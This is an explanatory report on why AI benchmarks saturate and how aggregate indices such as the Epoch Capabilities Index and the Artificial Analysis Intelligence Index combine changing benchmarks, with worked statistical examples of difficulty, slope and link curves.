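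Leaked problems raise scores and unfair tests lower them, so a plateau on SWE-bench Verified could come from either fault or from a real limit in the models. OpenAI was judging a test it competed on, but outsiders can check its complaint about unfair tests by reading the code.

The same models score very differently on the possible successors. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of real software problems, and 29.3% on FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%. Fable 5's score is therefore modestly higher than Opus 4.8's on SWE-Bench Pro but more than twice as high on FrontierCode.

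FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, grades each code change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis, it has 132 private tasks, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best launch score, 46%. The next month, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores are not comparable with June's 29.3% because the tasks had changed.

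Humanity's Last Exam also lost its place in the index long before saturation. Its best score was 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5, in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, and 54.8% on the official results page. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it among 14 "legacy" tests, along with the first CritPt and FrontierCode 1.1. The Center for AI Safety has also released a continually corrected version, which swaps some easy questions for harder ones from a reserve. Scale Labs says researchers can move to this version once frontier models begin to hit the original exam's noise ceiling, where faulty questions prevent further gains.

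The replacement in the index is HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Its top score at introduction was 68%, higher than the record on the exam it replaced. Part of the difference may come from the newer model that set the score, Claude Opus 5.5, but better questions probably account for some of it. A new test may therefore be easier than the one it replaces.

Difficulty can also be uneven within one exam. Half of the new questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, but 58% and 50% on the knowledge half. At this rate, models will saturate the reasoning questions well before the knowledge questions, and further gains in the overall score will then come mainly from the knowledge half.

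### What a survey of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on what makes benchmarks saturate. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. For their study, they selected 60 text-only benchmarks with public documentation, clear scoring and current results. Those taken from the reports had to appear in at least five of them, and the rest were added to fill gaps, such as tests in more languages. A team of 23 researchers recorded details of each benchmark, and the study examines 14 properties that might affect saturation, including the benchmark's age, number of questions, creators, languages, answer format and whether its test questions are public.

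Their definition of saturation requires both a tie among the top models and scores near the ceiling, but their index measures only the tie:

saturation index = exp(−R²), with R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best models have equal scores, and it falls towards 0 as they move apart. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five are within one point of each other and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five were 11.4 points apart and the index is 0.22. The study counts 0.7 or more as high saturation, so the 29 benchmarks (48%) in that category are those where the top models nearly tie. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation.

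Older benchmarks were somewhat more often saturated, with 54.5% of those more than five years old saturated compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This trend was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. How often a benchmark was cited made no clear difference once the researchers had allowed for age.

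Size was the other consistent predictor, and larger benchmarks were less saturated. Much of this effect comes from the formula for the saturation index. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%. With 100 questions, the index is 0.96, which is very high saturation. With 10,000 questions and the same scores, it is 0.64, which is only moderate. More questions make small differences easier to detect, which is a good reason to write them, but the result doesn't show that models take longer to master a large benchmark.

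Benchmarks with private test questions were about as saturated as public ones, and those that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as those with a fixed choice of answers. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that designers should not rely on either of these common safeguards to keep a benchmark useful.

The evidence on secrecy is very limited because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The comparison of answer formats uses more data, with 28 fixed-choice benchmarks and 31 free-form ones, but a real difference of 20 percentage points could still easily go unnoticed. The study gives no reason to expect much from either safeguard, but it can't rule out a useful effect.

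Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Multilingual benchmarks also appeared more resistant than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. The 40 benchmarks with known faults were more saturated than the 20 without, but they were also older. Faults may help models reach top scores through shortcuts, or people may have had more time to find faults in older benchmarks.

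None of these comparisons can establish a cause. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to any fixed test, but say their data do not identify the mechanism. The comparisons also fit a simpler explanation, that designers wrote the older benchmarks for weaker models, so frontier models have had more time to surpass them. To separate the two, researchers could give today's models an old test that developers had never seen. The models should do no better on it than their predecessors did if only tuning mattered, but nearly as well as on a public test of the same difficulty if general progress mattered.

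### Are benchmark lifetimes shrinking?

The speed at which scores rise varies as much among tests from the same period as between older and recent ones. Scores on the older MMLU took two and a half years to go from 48.9% to 86.4%, while scores on the recent ARC-AGI-3 went from almost nothing to 79% in eight months. ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam both appeared in the first half of 2025, and about a year and a half later the best score had risen by 93 points on the first and by about 42 on the second. The same companies were building the models, so a general change in the speed of progress can't explain that difference. The tests differ in subject, range of difficulty and how directly developers can train for them.

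Lists of saturated benchmarks also exaggerate any decline in benchmark lifetimes. Suppose half of each year's new benchmarks last one year and half last five. By the end of 2026, all the benchmarks launched at the start of 2021 are saturated, and they lasted three years on average. Only the short-lived half of those launched at the start of 2024 are saturated, and they lasted one year. In a list of saturated benchmarks, the average lifetime would appear to have fallen by two-thirds when nothing had changed. A fair comparison would measure what share of all the benchmarks launched each year were saturated within a fixed period, such as 18 months.

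Akhtar and colleagues compared benchmarks of different ages at one time and did not record when each one became saturated. Their figures are compatible with shrinking benchmark lifetimes, because the youngest group was almost as saturated as the oldest despite having had much less time. However, the oldest group contains only benchmarks that people still use. Developers may have dropped the ones that saturated quickly, which would make old benchmarks look more durable than they were.

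The point at which benchmarks are replaced has also changed. MMLU stayed in use until models were close to its practical ceiling. Humanity's Last Exam left the index at around 55%, and a new version replaced FrontierCode 1.1 within months of the first FrontierCode results. If researchers now replace tests at lower scores, the time between replacements gets shorter even when models improve at a constant rate.

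A benchmark's lifetime is the size of its step up in difficulty divided by the speed at which capability improves. If lifetimes measured in a consistent way have fallen, that would suggest faster progress, unless designers have been making the steps smaller.

### Designers who aim as high as they can

There is a good argument that benchmark designers make each new test as hard as they can, rather than setting it a comfortable distance ahead of current models. Humanity's Last Exam was intended to be the last academic exam of its kind, and nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions contributed to it. Frontier models scored under 1% on the tasks in ARC-AGI-3. If designers make the largest step they can and models still catch up within a year or two, the natural explanation is that models are improving very fast.

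The published version of the exam paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), supports this view. In it, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors write that benchmarks are not keeping pace in difficulty, and the abstract no longer presents the exam as the final one of its kind.

Designers do not always underestimate the models, though. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on the exam by the end of 2025. Scores rose quickly, but the best was still 44.7% about a year after release and did not reach 55.5% until mid-2026.

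A more serious difficulty is that aiming as high as possible does not keep the steps the same size. Most benchmarks need questions that experts can write and check at a reasonable cost, which limits how hard they can be. If that limit is 100 on some true scale of capability, and models start at 40 and gain 20 a year, a test written at the limit now will last three years. One written next year will last two, and one written the year after will last one. Lifetimes shrink even though every designer has aimed as high as possible and progress has not sped up.

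How close designers are to such a limit depends on the supply of hard questions. Questions must get harder as frontier models improve if they are to stay useful, and Esposito and Zhang argue that few people can write the harder ones. In their model, each further increase in difficulty costs more than the one before. Private test-makers also invest too little, because most of the benefit of a good public measure goes to others.

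The rising cost of harder questions is an assumption of the model. Esposito and Zhang support it with data on more than 1,000 credentialed professionals from micro1, a platform that supplies expert labour, where people with scarce judgement are paid more. This fits the assumption but doesn't show how fast the cost of a good question rises with difficulty. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam, $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, suggest that difficult questions were still fairly cheap in 2025.

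Time is an obstacle as well as cost, because some harder tasks take people so long that checking them is a large project. If three specialists each try 40 tasks that take a working week, the human comparison alone needs 4,800 hours. A test that takes a year to build is also designed around models that will be a year out of date when it appears. If its designers do not allow for this, the effective step up in difficulty is smaller than they intended, and faster progress shrinks it further. Short benchmark lifetimes would then make a real acceleration look larger than it is.

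Research problems can avoid the limit on exam questions because nobody has to know in advance how hard the hardest one is. First Proof gives models research-level mathematics problems in small batches. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch. But with only ten problems, one more correct answer changes the score by ten points, so the uncertainty over whether the model solved six or seven is as large as many of the gains that people read from benchmark charts.

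Designers could also follow ARC-AGI and look for new kinds of task that are easy for people. They can keep doing this after expert knowledge runs out, as long as people still have some abilities that models lack. ARC-AGI-3 shows that such abilities still existed in March 2026, and that models acquired most of the ones it tests within eight months. This is direct evidence of rapid improvement, since it compares scores on a single test and doesn't require an estimate of how much harder one benchmark is than another. Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, because developers knew its format from March and could train models on similar tasks. Even so, closing a known gap that quickly is real progress. We can't conclude that developers now close such gaps faster than they used to unless we know that the gap in ARC-AGI-3 was at least as wide as the earlier ones.

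## How do aggregate indices put different benchmarks on one scale?

The simplest aggregate index is an average of benchmark scores. It is easy to calculate and check, but it doesn't account for how hard the benchmarks are, so replacing an easy one with a hard one lowers the models' averages. A stitched index uses models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, and adjusts for that difficulty when estimating the models' capabilities. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

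### What happens to an average when its tests change

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The refined exam HLE-Diamond counts for 10%, so a model that gains 10 points on it gains one point on the index. If a model scores 90% on a test with that weight, and the firm replaces the test with an equally weighted one on which the model scores 20%, the model's index score falls by 7 points although the model hasn't changed.

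Artificial Analysis has made many such swaps. In January 2026 it removed tests of general knowledge, programming and school competition mathematics, and added tests of office work, factual recall and research physics. VentureBeat reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50. If the index had been an equal average of ten tests, this fall would mean that models scored about 77 points lower on the three new tests than on the three old ones. The firm also changed the weights, so this is only a rough estimate.

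| Version | Start | Main changes to the tests | Score of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Added command-line tasks and customer-service conversations | 73 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Replaced three nearly solved tests with harder ones | 50 at launch, 61 in June |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Removed a saturated test of following instructions and upgraded three others | 60 |
| 4.1.1 | August 2026 | Changed the graders and updated one test | 63 |
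| 4.2 and 4.3 | September 2026 | Removed GPQA Diamond as saturated, added two tests of professional work and replaced two others | – |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Removed four tests, added three and kept only the hard part of CritPt | 57 |

The top score in the last column fell from 73 in late 2025 to 57 in late 2026, even though the models improved. According to Artificial Analysis, the 57 belongs to GPT-6 Astra, which is much more capable than any model available in late 2025. Scores are informative within a single version. From January to early June, the list of tests stayed the same and the top score rose by 11 points. By November, none of the ten tests in version 4.0 remained in its original form.

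Adding a fixed number of points to the newer scores does not work as a way to join two versions of an index, as the June 2026 update shows. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the scores from just before the change, and Artificial Analysis published the new ones, rounded to whole points, nine days later.

| Model | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 5 |
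| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | 11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 4 to 10 points behind Claude Opus 4.8, and DeepSeek V4 Pro overtook MiMo-V2.5-Pro. No fixed adjustment can convert the first set of scores into the second, because the new tests gave more weight to long tasks done with tools, and some models are much better at these than others.

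Swapping benchmarks can also change how large an improvement looks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it scored about the same on the index as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 4.2 of the index, on which Astra led Sol by 4 points. Changing how the tests are marked had much less effect, as most models moved by less than a point when Artificial Analysis replaced its graders in August.

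Some tests have no percentage score to average. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces Elo ratings, which come from comparing models in pairs, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It reported that Astra was about 90 Elo points ahead of Sol on this test in September. At the test's 15% weight, that lead adds 0.7 points to the gap between them on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make it 1.4 points.

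When its index changes version, Artificial Analysis rescores models on the new tests, which keeps each version consistent but leaves gaps for models it hasn't retested. Raschka (2026) likewise keeps a separate score for each version in a gallery of models, and a model with no score on version 5.0 gets "N/A" even if it had one on the previous version. Keeping versions separate is the safe way to use an average, but it can't produce a trend that continues after the tests are replaced.

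### How one shared model links two tests

A stitched index can continue through a change of tests because it estimates the difficulty step. Ho and colleagues do this with their logistic formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Each model has a single capability C for all benchmarks, and each benchmark has a single difficulty D and a single slope α for all models.

Rearranging the formula gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

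C − D = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

The logarithm here is called the log-odds of the score. With a slope of 1, it equals the distance itself:

| Score | Model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty |
|---|---|
| 12% | −2 |
| 27% | −1 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | +1 |
| 88% | +2 |
| 95% | +3 |

Suppose a model scores 88% on an old test and 27% on a new one, and both slopes are 1. The model's ability is 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 1 unit below the new test's, so the new test is 3 units harder.

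This link makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. If a second model scores 50% on the old test and a third scores 50% on the new one, the third is 3 units more capable. The formula predicts that it would score 95% on the old test.

The link also prevents the sudden drop that occurs in an average when a new test replaces an old one. Here, the average would fall from 88 to 27. If the old test's difficulty is set at 0, the first model's capability is 2 whichever test we use to calculate it.

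### How two shared models reveal the slopes

The answer of 3 units depended on the assumption that both slopes were 1. A second shared model can test that. Suppose it scores 50% on the old test and 12% on the new one:

| | Log-odds on the old test | Log-odds on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| First model (88% and 27%) | 2 | −1 |
| Second model (50% and 12%) | 0 | −2 |
| Gap between the models | 2 | 1 |

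Capability is a property of the models, so the difference between the two models is the same on both tests. The gap in their log-odds is that difference multiplied by the test's slope. The gap is half as large on the new test, so the new test's slope must be half the old one's. With a slope of 0.5, the first model's log-odds of −1 mean that its capability is 2 units below the new test's difficulty. The new test is therefore 4 units harder than the old one, not 3.

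Splicing benchmarks by their starting and finishing scores misses how the tests differ in difficulty and slope. Suppose a designer sets the new test's difficulty twice as far above the best model's ability and halves the test's slope. That model's score at launch stays the same, so a chart of the best scores doesn't show the change at that point. The scores of two or more models on both tests can reveal it.

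Real scores give rougher estimates of the slopes. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and 13.4%. The gap between the two models in log-odds is 0.60 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.99 on FrontierCode, which makes FrontierCode's slope about 1.65 times as steep. If Opus 4.8 had scored 3 points higher on FrontierCode, the ratio would have been 1.26. So although two models are enough to solve the equations, estimating the slopes reliably takes many more.

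### Fitting all the scores together

The study by Ho and colleagues covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It has only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, so about four-fifths are missing. The fit estimates one capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. That is 255 unknown numbers, or about one for every five available scores.

There are more scores than unknowns, so no set of values reproduces every score exactly. The program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The fitting usually takes a few seconds.

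The links between benchmarks can be indirect. An early model and a recent one may share no benchmark, but a model released between them may share one with each. If no model connected two groups of benchmarks, the scores would not show how far apart the groups were. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these do little to connect the data.

Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use the same setup for every model, and the rest come from outside sources, where prompts and tools vary. When a model had several scores on one benchmark under different settings, the researchers kept the highest. They left out systems built for one benchmark, because a high score on it would make the underlying model look more capable than it is.

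The fitted numbers account for most of the variation in scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, meaning that they explained 81% of the variation between models. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it was 0.71. These figures measure the formula's fit to scores the program had already used, so they don't show how well it would predict new ones.

New benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. Most models score near zero on them, and the curve is almost flat at such low scores, so a score of 1% is consistent with a wide range of difficulties. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are.

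### Choosing a zero and a unit

Shifting or rescaling all the fitted numbers leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the researchers have to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues did this by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1.

For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says that the scale is arbitrary and has no maximum, and that only comparisons between scores are meaningful.

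Those two models scored 1.81 and 2.65 in the study by Ho and colleagues, so 0.84 units on the study's scale equal 20 ECI points, and one unit is about 24 points. The table converts six of the study's estimates at this rate and compares them with the index as it stood on 1 September 2026, using data published by Epoch AI.

| Model | Capability in the 2025 study | Converted to ECI points | ECI in September 2026 |
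|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 126.7 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

The two sets agree to within 1.5 points, even though Epoch AI had added many models and scores in the meantime, so the positions of these older models are fairly stable.

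### The current version of the index

The ECI now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the same formula as the original study, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which estimates a probability distribution for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best value. A model's published ECI is the mean of its distribution. Epoch AI also publishes an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the model's capability, if the method's assumptions hold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition.

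The new method also treats random variation more realistically. Scores vary most near 50% and least near 0% or 100%, and some benchmarks are noisier than others. If scores on a benchmark typically miss the prediction by 10 points at 50%, the method sets the typical miss at about 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. It estimates each benchmark's noise separately, so noisier benchmarks have less influence on the models' positions.

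To receive an ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts every benchmark on a common range. If a model qualifies, its scores outside those limits are kept too. The rule exists because scores near either end are weak evidence of a model's ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, going from 50% to 51% requires an increase of half an ECI point, but going from 97% to 98% requires about 5 points. One faulty question near the ceiling could therefore move the estimate as much as several months of progress.

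Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, the first of the abstract puzzle tests. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

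At 14 ECI points a year, the best score would take two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but less than a year on ARC-AGI. The same rate of capability growth would therefore look like a slow climb on WeirdML and a sudden leap on ARC-AGI. A plain average treats a 10-percentage-point gain on either test as equal progress. On the ECI, a gain of that size in the middle of the range corresponds to roughly 5 points of capability on WeirdML and 2 on ARC-AGI.

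### The trend and the record

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 ECI points. They calculated the rate only from models that set a new record at release.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that scores had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The faster trend is a straight line fitted to 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. GPT-5 Pro is the farthest from the line, at only about 2 points below it.

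In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. Six days later, it found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

The main argument for taking the trend seriously is that the method estimates a model's capability without using its release date or the amount of computing power that went into it. Yet when Ho and colleagues plotted the estimates against release dates, the frontier rose in a nearly straight line.

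A stitched index estimates the difficulty steps between benchmarks from the scores, so its trend could have come out curved. This is an advantage over adding or multiplying the gains on successive benchmarks, which ignores those steps. The two rates of 6 and 14 points a year show that the method doesn't always produce the same slope. The rise itself proves little, because a list of record-holders can only go up. The interesting result is how even the rise is, though the choice of benchmarks and the assumed logistic curve may account for some of that evenness.

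### Why published scores change

A model's ECI can change without anyone retesting the model, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. Suppose a model's only useful score is 50% on a new test. A second model took both this test and an old one with difficulty 0, and its scores imply that the new test is 3 units harder. The first model's capability is then 3. If a third model's scores on both tests imply a gap of only 2.6 units, the fit might settle on 2.8, and the first model's capability would fall to 2.8.

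New results can also stretch the whole scale because two models' scores are fixed. If they bring the underlying estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 closer together by 5%, Epoch AI still sets the two models at 130 and 150, so every other distance on the scale grows by about 5%. A model at 140 moves up by half a point, but a model at 170 moves up by 2 points. The effect is largest for models far from the two fixed points, such as the newest frontier models and the weakest early ones.

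Claude Fable 5 scored 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160 in June 2026, according to the news site ProPakistani. By September, their scores had risen to 162.5 and 161.7. Stretching the scale by about 5% would be enough to explain both increases, although new test results could also have caused them. Fable 5's one-point lead made news in June, but the September intervals overlapped almost entirely (159 to 166 for Fable 5 and 159 to 165 for GPT-5.5 Pro), so the index could not show which model was more capable.

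Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* has more recent scores. It compares that model with others, which it identifies by company and release date.

| Model | ECI in September 2026 | More recent ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 148 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 152 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 153 |

Stretching the scale can't explain the change for Claude Opus 4.5, because in September it was level with GPT-5, which stays at 150 however much the scale stretches. New scores, revised benchmark difficulties or a change in the fitting method must have moved it relative to GPT-5. The September analysis estimated uncertainty by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data, whereas Epoch AI now describes a Bayesian method.

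A 2-point change is small compared with the rise since 2023, but it equals about seven weeks of progress at the current rate, which matters when comparing a new record with an old trend line. The September line predicted about 168 for early November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was at the top of the range. But the line and the record come from different fits, and the more recent page lists the best score as 173. To measure how far Fable 5.2 exceeded the trend, Epoch AI would have to redraw the line using earlier models' scores from the same fit as Fable 5.2's.

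## Which distortions from benchmark choice remain in an aggregate index?

A stitched index such as the ECI avoids the worst fault of a plain average, which falls whenever a harder test replaces an easier one. But it still depends on which benchmarks exist and on statistical assumptions about them. These rarely affect which of two models from different years ranks higher, but they can greatly affect how fast AI seems to be improving, which the ECI's trend line is meant to show.

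### The assumed curve decides how big each step is

The link function is the assumed curve that turns the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into an expected score. The ECI uses the logistic curve for every benchmark. On that curve, going from 88% to 95% takes nearly the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%. Other rising curves give very different answers:

| Assumed curve | Spread of task difficulty it implies | Gain needed to go from 88% to 95%, if 50% to 73% takes 1 |
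|---|---|---|
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | Even, with a definite easiest and hardest task | 0.30 |
| Normal | Few tasks far from the middle | 0.77 |
| Logistic | Slightly more tasks far from the middle | 0.96 |
| Cauchy | Some tasks enormously easier or harder than the rest | 4.3 |

The figures come from using each curve to convert scores into capability. On the logistic curve, scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% correspond to capabilities of 0, 0.99, 1.99 and 2.94, so the step from 50% to 73% is 0.99 and the step from 88% to 95% is 0.95. On the Cauchy curve, the same scores correspond to 0, 0.88, 2.53 and 6.31, so the steps are 0.88 and 3.79. The Cauchy curve approaches 100% very slowly because a few tasks are so hard that even a large gain in capability doesn't solve them.

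Benchmark scores give little evidence about which curve is right. Ho and colleagues refitted their data with the straight line instead of the logistic curve, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation, a test on scores left out of the fit. The typical error was 9.7 percentage points for the straight line and 9.9 for the logistic curve. Yet the step from 88% to 95% is less than a third as large under the straight line as under the logistic curve. The intervals that Epoch AI publishes around each model's ECI are calculated assuming the logistic curve, so they don't include this uncertainty.

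The broad picture stays the same under a different curve. Replacing every model's ECI with its rank discards all information about the distances between models, yet the ranks still correlate with the ECI at about 0.97. Any reasonable curve will therefore show a long climb since 2023, with much the same models at the top.

A high correlation between two indices isn't enough to support claims about speed, because two histories can correlate almost perfectly and still differ in pace. Suppose capability rises by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year for two more, the rates Epoch AI found for non-reasoning and reasoning models. Over those four years, the correlation with a straight line is 0.98. Replacing the ECI with an index that correlates with it at 0.97 could therefore remove an acceleration of that size or create one.

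Ranks are also a bad measure of the speed of progress. A company that releases an improvement in ten small instalments raises the top rank by ten, but releasing the same improvement as one big upgrade raises it by only one.

### When tests adapt to the models

Designers aim new tests at current models, and the people who build indices also consider those models when choosing which tests to include. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Whether a benchmark is unsaturated depends on how well models do on it, so AI progress helps determine which tests are used to measure that progress.

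Benchmark choice could hide a slowdown if each new test covers a narrower range of difficulty than the last, because scores then keep climbing quickly while capability grows more slowly. Wider ranges could similarly hide an acceleration.

A stitched index can correct for this by estimating the new test's slope from the scores of models run on both tests. But the correction is reliable only if the two tests' curves have the same shape apart from position and slope.

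Suppose the best score on an old test rises from 50% to 73% in one year. One newer model then scores 88% on that test and 27% on a new one, and another scores 95% and 50%. Over the following year, the best score on the new test rises from 50% to 73%. The question is whether progress was faster in that year than in the first.

All four curves in the table are symmetrical, so on the new test the climb from 27% to 50% takes as much capability as the climb from 50% to 73%. The year's progress on the new test therefore equals the gap between the two shared models. Only the old test can show how large that gap is in the units of the earlier year, and there it is the step from 88% to 95%. The same scores then imply four different histories:

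- If the old test follows a straight line, progress slowed by 70%.
- If it follows a normal curve, progress slowed by about a quarter.
- If it follows a logistic curve, progress was nearly steady.
- If it follows a Cauchy curve, progress more than quadrupled.

The true shape depends on how the old test's designers distributed difficulty across its questions. A collection of school exercises with a few research problems added has a long upper tail, while a set of questions that all passed the same difficulty filter may have almost none. The ECI's formula assumes the same shape for every test, but nothing ensures that designers in different fields will produce it.

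Mokken scaling, a method from psychological testing, drops that assumption and requires only that more able test-takers do better on every item. It ranks test-takers but doesn't measure the distances between them, so it can't show whether progress is steady.

A stricter alternative, the Rasch model, requires every test to have the same slope, so that a given gain in capability multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor on each. The ECI's benchmarks don't meet this condition. A gain of 5 points multiplies the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and by 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Even if the tests had equal slopes, the unit would describe the odds of answering their questions correctly, which could still be a distorted measure of the skill the questions are meant to test.

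The example with two shared models is deliberately unfavourable because it relies on a single link near the top of the old test, where the curves disagree much more than in the middle. On all four curves, the step from 60% to 70% is 1.0 to 1.24 times as large as the step from 50% to 60%. The choice of curve would matter much less if many models had mid-range scores on both tests.

### Links near the ceiling and the floor

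New tests tend to appear when frontier models are close to the old test's ceiling, and the same models usually start near the new test's floor. Many of the scores that connect the two tests therefore come from the ends of the curves, where faulty questions also distort results the most.

Suppose 7% of the questions on an old test have wrong official answers, so that a perfect model would score 93%. Model A scores 88% and model B scores 91%. On a new test with no faulty questions, they score 12% and 27%. The log-odds should compare each score with the points still available below the true ceiling:

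log-odds = ln(score ÷ (ceiling − score))

Model A has 5 points left to gain and model B has 2, but a fit that assumes the wrong ceiling would put these at 12 and 9. The table shows the effect of this error, with the old test's slope set at 1 and its difficulty at 0.

| | Assumed ceiling of 100% | True ceiling of 93% |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's log-odds on the old test | 1.99 | 2.87 |
| Model B's log-odds on the old test | 2.31 | 3.82 |
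| Gap between the models on the old test | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Gap between the models on the new test | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slope of the new test | 3.1 | 1.05 |
| Difficulty of the new test | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Capability gained when the new test's best score goes from 27% to 73% | 0.64 | 1.9 |

Faulty questions on the old test put a ceiling on its scores, and ignoring that ceiling makes the two models look almost equally capable. Because the new test separates them so well, the fit then gives it a very steep slope, which shrinks the estimate of later gains on it to a third of their true size, even though the new test itself is sound.

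Epoch AI corrects for known faults by rescaling each benchmark so that random guessing counts as zero and the highest achievable score counts as 100%, according to its *Included benchmarks*. The adjustment can be large. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in tiers 1 to 3 and 40% of those in tier 4, so a raw score of 50% on tiers 1 to 3 counts as 88%.

Epoch AI corrected 135 problems across FrontierMath's four tiers and removed 12 on 12 June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI maintains this benchmark itself, so faults on that scale could also go unnoticed in benchmarks for which it only collects scores.

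Experts can find flawed benchmark questions without rechecking every one. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that flags questions with an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers across models. In tests on nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions that experts reviewed were flawed. The lab also cites earlier research that found errors in as many as 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

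Another option is to estimate each benchmark's ceiling along with its difficulty. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a study from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, suggests this to avoid fitting a saturated test as an extremely hard one.

Luck can distort the estimates when scores are near the floor. On a new test with 100 questions and a slope of 1, the formula places a model 4.6 units below the test's difficulty if it gets one question right, and 3.2 units below if it gets four right. Three lucky answers therefore move the estimated difficulty by 1.4 units, more than a rise in score from 50% to 73% would.

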